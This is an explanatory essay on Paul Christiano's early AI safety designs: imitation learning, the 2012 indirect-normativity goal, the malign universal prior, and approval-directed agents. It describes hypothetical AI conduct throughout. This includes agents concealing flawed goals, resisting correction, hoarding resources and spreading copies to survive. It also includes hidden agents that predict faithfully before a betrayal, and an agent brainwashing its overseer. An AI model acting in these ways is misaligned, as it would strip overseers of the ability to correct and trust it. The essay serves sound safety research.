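# Imitating and predicting humans as a basis for AI safety in Paul Christiano's early proposals

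## Why predicting a person looked safer than giving a machine a goal

Between 2012 and 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published a series of designs for AI systems that predict what a person would do, say or approve of, and then act on the prediction. AI safety is the study of how to keep capable AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns the problem of alignment, which is getting these systems to do what the people responsible for them intend. When Christiano began, most writers on alignment assumed that a powerful machine would have a goal, and asked which goal would be safe. He explored whether the machine could do without one. He also criticised several of his own designs, one of them severely.

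### The wrong-goal worry

A goal-directed agent chooses actions by how well their expected consequences serve a fixed objective. A chess program, for example, estimates where each available move leads and plays the one that most improves its chance of winning. The procedure doesn't account for what the programmers would think of the move. This is harmless in chess because the program can only move pieces. The worry is about a system that follows the same procedure but can take many more kinds of action, such as sending messages, spending money and running code.

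Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that giving a system a harmless goal does not make the system harmless. Sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless the designers explicitly counteract them. He illustrated this in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) with a chess-playing robot whose designers did not include theft or survival in its goal. More computing power, or more money for chess books and tutors, would increase the robot's expected wins. Getting these resources therefore becomes a subgoal, which it could pursue by breaking into computers and robbing banks. The robot also has reason to preserve itself, because it can't win games if it stops running. It could do so by spreading copies of itself over many places, so that losing any one copy matters less.

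The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the idea under the name instrumental convergence, arguing that systems with very different final goals would have reason to take the same intermediate steps. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to many readers, and *Timeline of AI safety* gives the book much of the credit for getting such concerns taken more seriously. Bostrom paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If that is right, making a system smarter does not by itself correct a bad goal.

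Together, these two claims imply that a small mistake in the objective can become a large one. If the designers leave out something they care about, a capable agent can predict that they will notice and try to change the objective. It can also predict that the change would lead to worse results by its current objective. Concealing the mistake, or stopping the designers from fixing it, therefore scores well. This problem gets worse as the agent becomes more capable.

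In 2012 this was an argument about idealised agents, with little experimental evidence behind it. Researchers have since formalised some of it, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes two of the results. Turner and colleagues defined power as the ability to accomplish a randomly chosen goal, and found that policies (rules for choosing actions) that are optimal for a reward tend to seek power. Cohen and colleagues observed that any behaviour that makes maximal long-term reward nearly certain must include extensive control over threats to the agent, including humans. Both results concern optimal or near-optimal behaviour, which real systems may never reach. Christiano nonetheless thinks the worry is no longer only theoretical. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that developers now train AI agents to get as much reward as possible, and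 that recent public incidents suggest such training can lead agents to undermine human control.

### Asking what a person would do

The alternative is to have the machine predict what a particular person would do in the situation, or which action that person would approve of, and then do that. Christiano's project summary for *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, a 2015 Future of Life Institute grant, presented this as a middle course between autonomous goal-directed systems and human control over every decision. Autonomous goal-directed systems are flexible, but dangerous if their goal is incorrect or incomplete. Human control keeps each decision tied to what the operator wants, but it becomes more limiting and more expensive as AI improves. Under the middle course, the system's behaviour depends on what the operator would have done if involved, so nobody has to write down what a good future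 looks like. If the operator would not rob a bank to pay for chess books, an accurate prediction of the operator would not include robbing one. An inaccurate prediction might produce odd or clumsy actions, but there is no obvious reason those actions would add up to a plan against the operator. This last step is a hope about what prediction errors look like, and critics have challenged it ever since.

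### Learning from examples and learning from reward

Predicting a person mostly takes ordinary machine learning. Supervised learning starts from a collection of inputs, each paired with the output a person gave, such as a photograph with the word "cat" or a French sentence with its English translation. The model assigns a probability to each possible output, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the person's actual answer. After enough adjustments, the model also does well on photographs outside the collection, provided they resemble the ones in it.

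Imitation learning applies this procedure to behaviour, with a situation as the input and what the person did in it as the output. Here, a predictor is a system that has learned to output what comes next, usually what a person will do or say. An imitator is a predictor that does what it predicts a person would do. The overseer, called Hugh in Christiano's posts, is the person whose behaviour or judgment the system predicts.

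Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers. The system tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Its great attraction is that it can find a move no human has ever played. But the reward acts as the goal, so if some unwanted behaviour happens to earn a high reward, the system may well find it. An imitator's training score depends only on how well it matched what the person did, not on what its actions achieve.

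The distinction between predicting a person and pursuing a goal is less clear for approval. Predicting whether people will approve of an action is a supervised task that is simple to set up. A reader replying to *Recent AI safety work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested standard methods such as logistic regression, which would output a probability of approval given the conditions, much as shops predict purchases. But a machine that picks the action with the highest predicted approval is again searching for a high number.

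An imitator that predicts the probabilities of a person's actions still needs a rule for choosing which action to take. Suppose a bookkeeper double-checks one invoice in five, and the system predicts a 20% chance of a check on each invoice. If it always takes the most likely action, it will never double-check anything, however good its predictions are. If it instead samples, choosing actions at random according to their predicted probabilities, it will double-check about one invoice in five. With perfect predictions, no observer could tell a sampling system's work from the bookkeeper's. Sampling also reproduces her mistakes, at the rate she makes them. Always taking the most likely action removes many of the rare mistakes, but the system would then go a whole year without a single check, which she would almost certainly never do.

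### Measuring the match

Write P(a) for the probability that the person takes action a in some situation, and Q(a) for the probability that the model gives to the same action. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · log( P(a) / Q(a) ), with the sum running over all actions a.

The KL divergence is the average extra surprise of an observer who expects Q when the actions come from P. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If the bookkeeper checks with probability 0.2 and the model assigns 0.5, the divergence is about 0.19 (with natural logarithms).

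The order of P and Q matters a great deal for safety. Ordinary training on human examples lowers D(P ‖ Q), which is high when the model gives little probability to things the person does. But D(P ‖ Q) barely rises when the model occasionally does things the person never does. Suppose a person always chooses the safe action, and a model chooses it 999 times in 1,000 and does something disastrous the other time. D(P ‖ Q) is then about 0.001, close to its minimum of zero, while D(Q ‖ P) is infinite because the model gives some probability to an action the person never takes.

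Developers use the second order when they tune language models by reinforcement learning. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* explains that they constrain the new policy to stay close, in KL divergence, to a more familiar "base policy". They give up the policies that would earn the most reward in the hope of avoiding catastrophic ones. But a small divergence does not guarantee a good copy. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano argued that when a machine cannot match a person exactly, the closest match by KL divergence can be one that nobody wants.

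Fidelity is how closely an imitator's behaviour matches the person's. Average fidelity is the match over typical inputs, and worst-case fidelity is the match over every input, including very rare ones and ones designed to cause trouble. An imitator that departs from the person once in 10,000 decisions has high average fidelity, but if it makes a million decisions a day, about a hundred of them will differ from the person's. In a translation system, that means a hundred bad sentences. In a system that controls money or machinery, the harm depends on which decisions differ, and average fidelity doesn't measure that.

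A good average fidelity score holds only for inputs like those in the test. Many different models can agree on every training example and disagree everywhere else, and scoring them on those examples will not distinguish them. Statistical theory gives some assurance that a good score will carry over to new inputs, but only if they come from the same source as the old ones.

An imitator's own mistake may also put it in a situation that the person would never have got into, and for which there are therefore no examples. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong as well. Even if mistakes are independent, small error rates add up over a long task. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is about 63%.

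### Imitation was already common

Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that imitating humans was already close to the standard way to build AI. Few researchers said they worked on imitation learning, but object recognition systems copied the people who labelled the pictures, translation systems copied translators, and voice transcription systems copied transcribers. The main exception he saw was reinforcement learning. Game-playing programs also usually optimised an external objective, though he noted a recent result on playing Go by copying experts. Even within reinforcement learning, researchers found it hard to define rewards that produced a particular behaviour outside very simple domains. They were putting significant effort into designing rewards, and some had turned to imitation.

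Christiano conceded that "imitation" might not be a useful way to think about training a translation system, but he thought the two were equivalent from the standpoint of control. He wrote that the difficulty with scaling up such methods was that "they may simply stop working", not that they would become dangerous, and that developers would then replace or augment them. Examples of human work are a poor guide to tasks no human can do, so a developer who wants superhuman performance has a reason to use reinforcement learning. On this view, the threat to safety comes from whatever replaces imitation. A safe design therefore has to be competitive, meaning about as capable and as cheap as the best AI built without it, or developers won't use it.

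The claim about danger is easiest to accept for narrow systems, such as a transcription system that gets words wrong when it fails. Researchers disagree about whether a far more capable predictor of people would fail so mildly, and Christiano has taken both sides. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend the optimistic view against six arguments, one of which they trace to something Christiano wrote in 2016.

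His forecast that developers would augment imitation has held up better. *What just happened?*, a critical history of recent alignment research, notes that Christiano's case for iterated amplification, the last of his designs, relied heavily on the safety of imitation. The language model papers he later wrote with colleagues at OpenAI all added reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve performance.

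Christiano also did not want safety researchers to wait for imitation to become the dominant technique. *Unsupervised learning and AI control* discusses learning from unlabelled data, which he thought was best modelled as good prediction. He saw a good case for working on reinforcement learning while it was the available technique, and for giving unsupervised learning more thought as it matured.

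### The designs in order

Christiano wrote most of the early posts as a graduate student. Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) places him at the University of California, Berkeley, in May 2015. According to AXRP (2021), an interview podcast, he finished his doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then did alignment research at OpenAI. He published the first design on his blog Ordinary Ideas and most of the others on a second blog, hosted on Medium and supported by the Future of Life Institute. He also put copies on Arbital, a site for explanatory articles. The Arbital index, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* (2016), lists 41 posts.

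Christiano later ran AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that he now heads the Alignment Research Center and has recently joined OpenAI's board. He founded the center, a nonprofit, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), an account of the lectures he gave in Toronto that November.

Christiano came to use the term act-based agents for systems guided by the user's preferences about the next action, as opposed to distant outcomes. Several of these designs fit that description:

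- April 2012: a human defined by prediction, in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), which Christiano did not consider an adequate solution.
- 2014: approval-directed agents, which take the action they predict the overseer would rate highest after considering it at length.
- 2015: counterfactual oversight, in which predictions of the overseer replace most actual oversight.
- By early 2016: direct imitation, the "copycat" that does whatever it predicts its user would do.
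- By early 2016: HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", a person who answers questions with the help of perfect imitations of that same person, who have the same help.
- Around 2018: iterated amplification, in which a person working with many copies of the current model produces the training data for the next one.

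## The 2012 proposal: defining a human by prediction, and the danger in a very general predictor

Christiano's first design did not give up on goals. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano tried to write down, with full mathematical precision, a goal that a powerful agent could pursue without disaster. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's name for specifying an AI's values indirectly. *Indirect normativity*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, gives the example of referring to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The difficulty is that "what a person would value after enough thought" isn't a mathematical expression, and the proposal is a recipe for turning it into one:

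1. Put a person at a computer and record everything they see and everything they type.
2. Consider all the programs that reproduce the record, giving much more weight to the shorter ones. Use these programs as the definition of the person. They fix what the person would type in response to any input, including inputs that nobody ever showed them.
3. Define a hypothetical situation in which this person has a vast amount of computing power and as much time as they need. They could run many copies of themselves to work on the question.
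4. Take what the person finally writes down as the AI's goal.

The person can finish by defining a single number rather than listing values. For instance, the number could be the output of a program that models the outside world, including the AI, and scores how well things go there. The AI then acts to make that number high. It can do this without running the whole simulation by reasoning about what the person would probably write, as a reader of the proposal can.

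The proposal uses prediction only in the second step, to define the person. The resulting AI is a fully goal-directed agent, so everything in the last section about resources and self-preservation applies to it. If working out the person's answer took a lot of computing, the AI would have a reason to seize computers before it knew the answer.

### What "not terrible" meant

Christiano did not consider the proposal adequate. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal to meet a bar he called "not terrible". A goal meets this bar if it does not obviously lead to terrible consequences when an agent pursues it without caveats or restrictions. The goal "win at chess" does not meet it, because the robot in Omohundro's example robs banks in pursuit of that goal.

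The 2012 goal does better because a person with unlimited time can notice that a first attempt at a goal would go wrong when taken literally, and rewrite it. The record also fixes the definition, and the living person's later behaviour is not part of it, so an AI gains nothing by deceiving or threatening that person.

The goal could also fail because the hypothetical person goes mad or is too foolish for the task. They might think about the AI that will act on their answer, which would give the AI some indirect influence over what they write. The programs also have to behave like the person in a situation very far from anything in the record, which covers a few weeks of typing and not centuries of thought in a simulated room. Matching the person closely on ordinary questions, on average, is weak evidence that they would do so after centuries of thought. Christiano later returned to the problem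 of defining a person's considered judgment with HCH, which uses many short consultations.

Even if the person is wise and patient, the second step remains a problem because it assumes that the shortest programs that fit the record are programs about the person.

### Weighting programs by their length

The rule for weighting programs comes from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s on an ideal method of prediction, and it goes by the name of the Solomonoff prior or universal prior. A prior is a set of probabilities for hypotheses before any evidence comes in. Here every hypothesis is a computer program, and a program p that is ℓ(p) bits long gets a weight of about 2^(−ℓ(p)). Each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of seeing a string of data x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

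M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), with the sum running over all programs p whose output begins with x.

To predict the next symbol, divide. The probability that a 1 comes after 0101 is M(01011) / M(0101).

Suppose the record contains a bookkeeper's decisions on 1,000 invoices, all dated before 2030. She paid the ones under $500 and queried the rest. Program A is 100 bits long and applies that rule. Program B is 110 bits long and applies the same rule until the end of 2029, then pays everything. Both fit the record perfectly. Because A is 10 bits shorter, it has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of B. If these were the only two candidates, the predictor would assign A a probability of 99.9%, and it would predict that she queries an $800 invoice arriving in January 2030.

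Another thousand invoices from 2029 would not change these odds, because both programs predict them equally well. The odds depend only on the programs' lengths, which vary with the programming language. In a language where B were ten bits shorter than A, the same predictor would be 99.9% confident that the bookkeeper pays the $800. Any general-purpose language can run programs from any other through an interpreter, so the difference in a program's length between two languages has a fixed limit, but that limit can be far more than 20 bits.

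The rule is attractive because it has a guarantee that takes one line to prove. If some program p reproduces the data, its weight is one of the terms in the sum, so M(x) is at least 2^(−ℓ(p)). The predictor's total surprise, −log₂ M(x), is therefore at most ℓ(p) bits, however long the data runs. With program A in the sum, the predictor's total surprise over the bookkeeper's entire career is at most 100 bits, where a fifty-fifty guess adds one bit. A similar result holds for data with randomness in it. However, nobody can compute M exactly, because no general procedure can tell which programs eventually produce output and which run forever. This was tolerable for the 2012 proposal, since the prior served to define a goal and the AI only had to reason about it.

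### Programs that are about something else

*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano 2011), published four months before the proposal, lists ways this kind of definition can fail to define what it is meant to define. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour may consist mainly of that description, which tells us nothing about the person alone. Somebody with far greater resources might be simulating the person, and could then work out what the person will say, or control the record by changing the person's surroundings without the person noticing. An agent who realises that others are trying to specify its behaviour might also shape its output with that in mind. Changing the measure of simplicity might address some of these problems, but Christiano saw no ready general solution.

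The alignment researcher Mark Xu illustrates the danger with an example in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), an exposition of Christiano's argument. Suppose the task is to predict what someone will type next. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole Earth, a third simulates the universe from its beginning, and both then look up what the person types. A fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours, and reports what the person types in their simulation.

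The prior depends only on a program's length, not on how long it runs, so the program that simulates just the room may not be favoured, as common sense suggests it would be. A description of one room and one brain contains an enormous amount of detail, whereas the universe may have started in a very simple state. A program that simulates the whole universe could therefore be shorter, even though it needs a complicated procedure to find one keyboard in all of space and time. If the other universe is simpler than ours, the fourth program could be shorter still.

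Xu uses a made-up programming language to explain why such a roundabout route can be the shortest. The language is like Python, except that the programmer has to type every character of code ten times unless it is in quotation marks. Python's exec command runs quoted text as code, so the shortest way to write almost any program is to type exec the long way and put ordinary Python in the quotation marks. If the new language had a safety feature that Python lacks, nearly all of the shortest programs would bypass it.

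### The 2016 argument

Christiano expanded on this hazard in his 2016 post *What does the universal prior actually look like?* He argued that the universal prior may be "malign", meaning that agents with their own aims control a significant share of its predictions.

The argument starts from the claim that a universe containing intelligent life can have a very short description. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule and can produce very complicated patterns. Programmers who compete to write short code have written it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu guesses that a starting pattern from which life would evolve would add 8 bytes and a rule for reading off an output would add 2, and estimates 10 to 1,000 bytes in total. The 8-byte guess is the weakest figure, because nobody has seen intelligence evolve in the Game of Life.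 But there is a lot of room for error, because Xu estimates that any program that correctly describes a person using the universal prior to make an important decision needs at least a million bytes.

Next, the inhabitants have to discover that they have influence. They can learn their own physics, notice that it is simple, and conclude that programs describing their universe carry weight in the prior. Each program also needs an output rule, such as reading one particular location at regular intervals, so whoever controls that location controls what the program predicts. Xu's example from our own universe is a program that prints 1 or 0 every hour, starting in the year 2100, according to whether there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon. This rule is too complicated to have much weight, but the inhabitants would look for the simplest locations they could reach. One objection is that they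 cannot influence the very simplest outputs, because these begin long before any life evolves. Christiano replies that a program that simulates our universe to predict a typist has the same difficulty, since it also has to start reading at an awkward place and time. The inhabitants' program only has to be simple compared with rivals that predict equally well.

People in other universes might use the prior to make decisions with large consequences, and the inhabitants would have reason to influence those decisions. Christiano describes how they could do so in a passage quoted by nostalgebraist (2024) in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The inhabitants search for places where somebody is using the prior for an important decision, especially with a version of the prior that favours their own universe. They pick one of these places at random, weighted by its importance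 to them, and output what they expect the decision-maker there to observe. Most of these outputs won't match our record, but some will, and the programs that describe those cases gain weight with each correct prediction.

The inhabitants also gain accuracy in the cases that matter to them by being selective. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours them, and that one decision in a thousand is important. If they ignore everything else, they can give the remaining cases a billion to a trillion times more weight, which is equivalent to making the program about 30 to 40 bits shorter.

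In the last step, the betrayal, the inhabitants predict correctly until a decision that matters, then output something that serves their own ends. The lie doesn't make this program longer, as it made program B longer than program A, because nobody has to write it in. The program specifies some physics and a place to read, and the inhabitants work out the strategy for themselves.

Another objection is that the scheme would use computing power the inhabitants could use for other things, though a civilisation with plenty of it might not mind. Civilisations with opposed aims might also cancel out each other's influence, but Xu notes that weight falls exponentially with length, so a single simple universe could have most of the influence over any one decision.

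If the argument works, the 2012 proposal is about the most attractive target possible for outsiders, because few decisions could matter more to them than the choice of a goal that will control the entire future. Following a suggestion of Christiano's, Xu considers people desperate enough to use the universal prior to construct such a goal. Xu expects the result to represent the values of some simulated universe, perhaps with a fraction of human values mixed in.

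### Cohen and Hutter's reply

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter discuss this argument in their defence of imitation learning, published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. They restate it in eight premises and call it the Cartesian Demon Argument, after Descartes's worry that a demon might have staged everything he had experienced. They accept that the hypothesis is coherent and that some programs of this kind would fit the data, but they deny that such programs would have much weight.

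According to Christiano, the beings draw their predictions at random from some distribution over important and exploitable worlds. Cohen and Hutter's main point is that another hypothesis draws from the same distribution directly, without the beings. They argue that this hypothesis is much simpler, because it doesn't have to describe a civilisation that happens to engage in such an odd project. It fits the record just as well and contains no beings who might be waiting for the right moment to lie.

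Cohen and Hutter also find a mistake in the part of the 2016 post that builds intuition. Christiano observed that an honest explanation has to specify where in the universe the data comes from, which is complicated enough to leave room for a simpler explanation. But the beings also have to pick the right location, and they are unlikely to do so for the same reason, so this difficulty counts against both explanations. Cohen and Hutter report that Christiano seemed to accept this when he answered a comment without disputing it, but that they have struggled to get clarity from him in more recent conversation.

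The reply is strong against a careless version of the argument, in which the beings' knowledge of our world adds nothing to the program's length, but it is less clear that it settles the matter. A program that directly spelled out an idea as complicated as "important and exploitable" might be long, while a few bytes of physics might produce beings who work the idea out for themselves, just as the shortest program in Xu's made-up language goes through exec. But the program with the beings also needs bits to pick out what they do from everything else they might have done. If one civilisation in a thousand took up the scheme, that would add about ten bits. Cohen and Hutter do not count the bits for either hypothesis. Xu guesses that a universe with such beings and its output rule would take 10 to 1,000 bytes, but gives no figure for the direct program, so the two cannot be compared.

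They add that if the explanation involving the beings really were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives too, and think that something like Descartes's demon has been feeding us our observations. That is hard to accept, but Christiano concludes that the universal prior leads to unacceptable beliefs, so someone who agrees with him could take this as another example.

### Which predictors the argument covers

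Strictly, the argument is about the universal prior, which no physical machine can use. Cohen and Hutter note that Christiano considers the argument possibly but not likely correct for the advanced AI systems that people will build.

nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argues that the gap between the ideal and the real predictor undermines the whole story. The beings live inside computable programs, so they cannot simulate anybody who uses an uncomputable prior. The people they can simulate must be using some practical substitute. A practical predictor has to give answers in reasonable time, so it will favour fast programs, and a program that simulates an entire universe, with billions of years of irrelevant galaxies, is extremely slow. The beings can therefore influence the universal prior, but can't work out what to do with the influence. They can understand practical predictors, but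 have almost no weight in them.

One commenter replied to nostalgebraist that manipulating a process does not require simulating it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and exploit that, without simulating the government. The commenter concedes that a predictor that made the best possible use of its computing power would be immune to such manipulation, since nothing inside it could predict better than the rest of it, but real predictors usually fall short of that.

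A speed prior penalises programs for running time as well as length. This would probably reduce the weight of simulated civilisations, which have to evolve and learn physics before they predict anything. In comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, one participant prefers a simpler fix that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. This predictor is computable, at least in principle, and keeps a version of the guarantee on total surprise. Another participant answers that such a limit would usually exclude an accurate simulation of our universe too. The search would then settle on whatever program happened to work, which might be a clever predictor with its own aims.

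They also disagree about what the guarantee is worth. It limits the total error over all predictions, but not when the errors happen. Assigning a one-in-a-billion chance to what actually occurs adds about 30 bits of error. If the shortest honest program is a million bytes long, or 8 million bits, the guarantee allows more than 250,000 such mistakes. A program that makes one loses most of its weight immediately, but if the prediction determined who controls a power grid, that may come too late.

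John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, put more trust in the guarantee. In his review of Xu's post, he pointed out that with enough data the universal prior predicts as well as any computable method, so agents who sacrifice accuracy for influence eventually lose their influence. He thought malign behaviour needed special circumstances, such as predictions that affect the events they are about. In reply, Christiano named two conditions that he considered sufficient for malign behaviour. The first is that nobody can get feedback on some important decisions, and the second is that the malign agents can recognise those decisions. The agents can then behave perfectly on all other decisions. Christiano agreed that the problem isn't important if people can get feedback on every important decision and have time to recover from a catastrophe. Under the 2012 proposal, people can't get this feedback,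 because nobody can ever check what the hypothetical person would have written.

Neural networks do not search through programs by length, but training still favours some of the models that fit the data over others, so networks have a kind of prior. Christiano argued in *Better priors as a safety problem* that this prior is "wrong", in that it makes networks need more data and generalise in ways that people would not endorse. He thought this was a safety problem, and not just an inefficiency, because the mismatch might do less harm to agents with certain simple goals than to systems that have to answer hard questions honestly. This claim is weaker than the 2016 argument and does not depend on civilisations in other universes.

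Christiano has become fairly relaxed about the universal prior itself. In the exchange with Wentworth, he called its malignness "unlikely to be very important in realistic cases". The trouble arises when a predictor is much weaker than the agents inside its own hypotheses, and he thought developers should avoid that situation anyway, because a system that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is wasting computing power it could have used to be smarter. Deleting the dangerous hypotheses would not fix this, because the system would then be weaker still and less able to compete with one whose developers had left them in.

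## Approval-directed agents: acting on predicted approval

The 2012 proposal asked a hypothetical person to judge the whole future, then made the answer an AI's goal. In December 2014 Christiano suggested asking for much less, namely a rating of the AI's next action. In the post, which survives as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Hugh is the human overseer and Arthur is the AI. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. In symbols, it picks the action a that maximises

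E[R(a)],

where R(a) is Hugh's considered rating of a, and E averages over everything Arthur is unsure about, including what Hugh would decide.

In chess, Arthur makes the moves that Hugh would think good after long study, so it passes over a winning move if Hugh would never see the point of it. A decision has to look good to both of them, so its quality is limited by the weaker of the two. Hugh might still want Arthur's help, because Arthur predicts his ratings and he rarely has to give any. The hypothetical Hugh can also have powerful computers, many assistants and a very long time to think, even if the real one doesn't. Hugh can also judge much smaller decisions, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next. Christiano thought that billions of small, well-judged decisions could add up to a system much smarter than Hugh. He also hoped that each agent could help Hugh oversee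 a stronger successor, an idea he later developed into iterated amplification.

Rating an action takes less wisdom than rating an outcome. *Abstract approval-direction*, a later post by Christiano on Arbital, gives the example of an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To guide the AI well, Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond given the AI's information, not which one actually does. Judging an entire future could require answers to questions that humanity has not yet settled, whereas people can already rate individual actions and record the ratings as training data. But Hugh still needs all the relevant information the AI has, which is a demanding requirement if the AI is smarter than he is.

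### Learning approval from examples

Christiano considered several ways to tell a machine what Hugh's rating means. The easiest case is a system that understands ordinary language, since a programmer can simply ask it what Hugh would say after a few hours' thought. The hardest is a system that only learns from labelled examples. For that case he proposed a loop:

1. Arthur keeps a model that predicts its own observations and the values of approval[T](a), the rating of action a at time T.
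2. At time T, it takes the action with the highest predicted approval[T](a).
3. It moves on to time T+1 and records what it observes.
4. Hugh can enter a rating for any action at any time, including actions that Arthur did not take.
5. Arthur updates its model and repeats the process.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts with the universal prior and maximises the total reward it will receive, would seize the device that delivers its reward if it could. Christiano claimed that Arthur, by contrast, would make no effort to manipulate Hugh's ratings, and he gave an example. Suppose that taking action X would lead Hugh to add 0.2 to all his ratings, but that he always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. If he would normally give X 0.5 and Y 0.6, a reward maximiser takes X, because it would receive 0.7 after X and only 0.6 after Y. Arthur compares the two actions in the same circumstances and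 takes Y, which Hugh rates higher whether or not he has added the 0.2.

A reader asked what would happen if Arthur found an argument that would brainwash Hugh into approving of everything Arthur did. Christiano replied that Arthur would first estimate how likely it was to use the argument, then use that probability to compare its options. Suppose the real Hugh would rate being left alone 0.9 and being brainwashed 0, while a brainwashed Hugh would rate them 0 and 1 respectively. If Arthur thinks it will brainwash Hugh with probability p, it expects a rating of 0.9 × (1 − p) for leaving him alone and p for brainwashing him. It therefore leaves him alone if p is below about 47% and brainwashes him if p is higher. A reward maximiser that looks one step ahead would always brainwash him, because it would expect a reward of 1 for doing so and 0.9 for leaving him alone.

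Arthur is safer than the reward maximiser, but the claim that it makes "no effort to manipulate" is too strong. Arthur's prediction about itself can be self-fulfilling, and Christiano conceded that he could not say which way that prediction would go. He relied more on two other protections. The designers can make each action too small to contain a whole attack, and they can define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action never happened.

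Outsiders are another risk. If Arthur expects someone other than Hugh to enter ratings later, it may start choosing actions that person would rate highly, and those actions may even give that person the opportunity to enter the ratings. The danger from the universal prior also applies here, because the simplest explanation of Hugh's ratings might be a program that imitates them in order to influence Arthur. Christiano thought the scheme was promising but would not have used it where the stakes were high.

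### The bridge

Arthur's uncertainty also affects how Hugh should rate actions. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will hold. Suppose Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. Crossing is the best action if the bridge holds, so its expected rating is 0.99, compared with 0.01 for a detour. Arthur therefore drives across, although few people would accept a 1% chance of a fatal fall to avoid a detour.

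Christiano suggested two remedies and thought Hugh should probably use both. Hugh could rate actions by what Arthur knew at the time, so that crossing earns a high rating only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe. Hugh could also make the ratings reflect how good or bad each result would be. If a safe crossing gets 1, a detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, the expected rating is 0.99 for crossing and 0.999 for the detour, so Arthur takes the detour.

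With these numbers, Arthur crosses only if the chance of collapse is below 0.1%. If Hugh had rated the detour 0.98, Arthur would have crossed even with a 1% chance of collapse. A small difference in ratings can therefore decide whether Arthur takes a deadly risk, and Hugh can't set the ratings without knowing what risks Arthur is considering. The second remedy also brings back some of the work of writing a goal, since Hugh has to say how much worse a collapse is than a delay, though only for one decision at a time.

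### When something goes wrong

Christiano's main safety claim was that approval-directed agents "fail gracefully". Suppose Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and rates actions without much thought. Arthur, the approval-directed agent, would do careless work, and Hugh would soon notice unless he had approved of Arthur hiding it. By contrast, an agent with a badly written goal might conceal the mistake to protect the goal. If Arthur turned out to be smarter than expected, Hugh would lose some of the benefit of its intelligence, but nothing surprising would happen.

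This is plausible for mistakes that make the ratings vaguer or noisier. It is less convincing for mistakes that give a particular harmful action a high rating, because Arthur takes whichever action is rated highest. Christiano also discussed what would happen if the designers specified the wrong overseer. If that overseer were a rational agent with its own aims, it would approve of actions that looked reasonable to Hugh until it was too late for him to fix the problem. This did not worry Christiano much, since a failed attempt to describe Hugh probably wouldn't describe another mind as intelligent as Hugh's.

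The second claim is that approval avoids "lock-in". An agent with a bad goal, decision rule or prior may never correct it. Very little of Arthur's design is fixed in this way. If Hugh would approve of changing its design, its reasoning or even its overseer, Arthur makes the change. If Hugh wants it to shut down, it shuts down, even if it predicts that it could help him more by running. This is an example of corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct or stop it. It depends on Arthur predicting Hugh well and on Hugh judging well. Hugh can still make a mistake that is hard to undo. For example, a manipulator who persuaded him to approve a new overseer would gain control of every later decision.

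Christiano's third claim was that Arthur's internal decisions could be approval-directed too. Predicting Hugh's ratings is hard, and Arthur might do it by pursuing goals internally, such as running a calculation because it will improve the prediction. Under Christiano's proposal, Arthur would instead run the calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. Christiano thought this could be even safer than maximising Hugh's approval of the final action. Hugh may give a high rating to a bad action that he doesn't understand, and an agent that searches for high ratings could find that action. An agent that took only steps Hugh would approve of would not look for his errors, because he would not approve of the search.

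*Abstract approval-direction* states the choice more precisely. Designers could choose every internal decision to raise V(a), the considered rating of the final action a, or they could give each internal decision i its own rating function Vᵢ. Christiano preferred separate functions where they were feasible, but did not think the first option was obviously dangerous, because the final action would still have to score well. Sceptics replied that internal ratings just move Hugh's errors from the final action to the internal decisions. The approach also cannot cover every internal step, because a program cannot check whether Hugh approves of moving a number between two registers without moving more numbers. Below some level, Arthur follows rules set by its designers or by training. IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects several related doubts, including the worry that the best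 way to predict the overseer may involve creating goal-directed parts that eventually overpower the rest. Christiano called the question of internal goals probably the most important one to follow up.

Christiano later changed his mind about one part of the 2014 post, its section on black-box search. This method tries many possible programs and keeps the ones that behave well, regardless of how they work internally. He had argued that it probably could not produce approval-directed agents, because there was little data on approval, the developers would not control the program's internal workings, and a program that earned approval in every test might do something else afterwards. For example, evolution selected people for having children, but people do not reliably try to have as many as possible.

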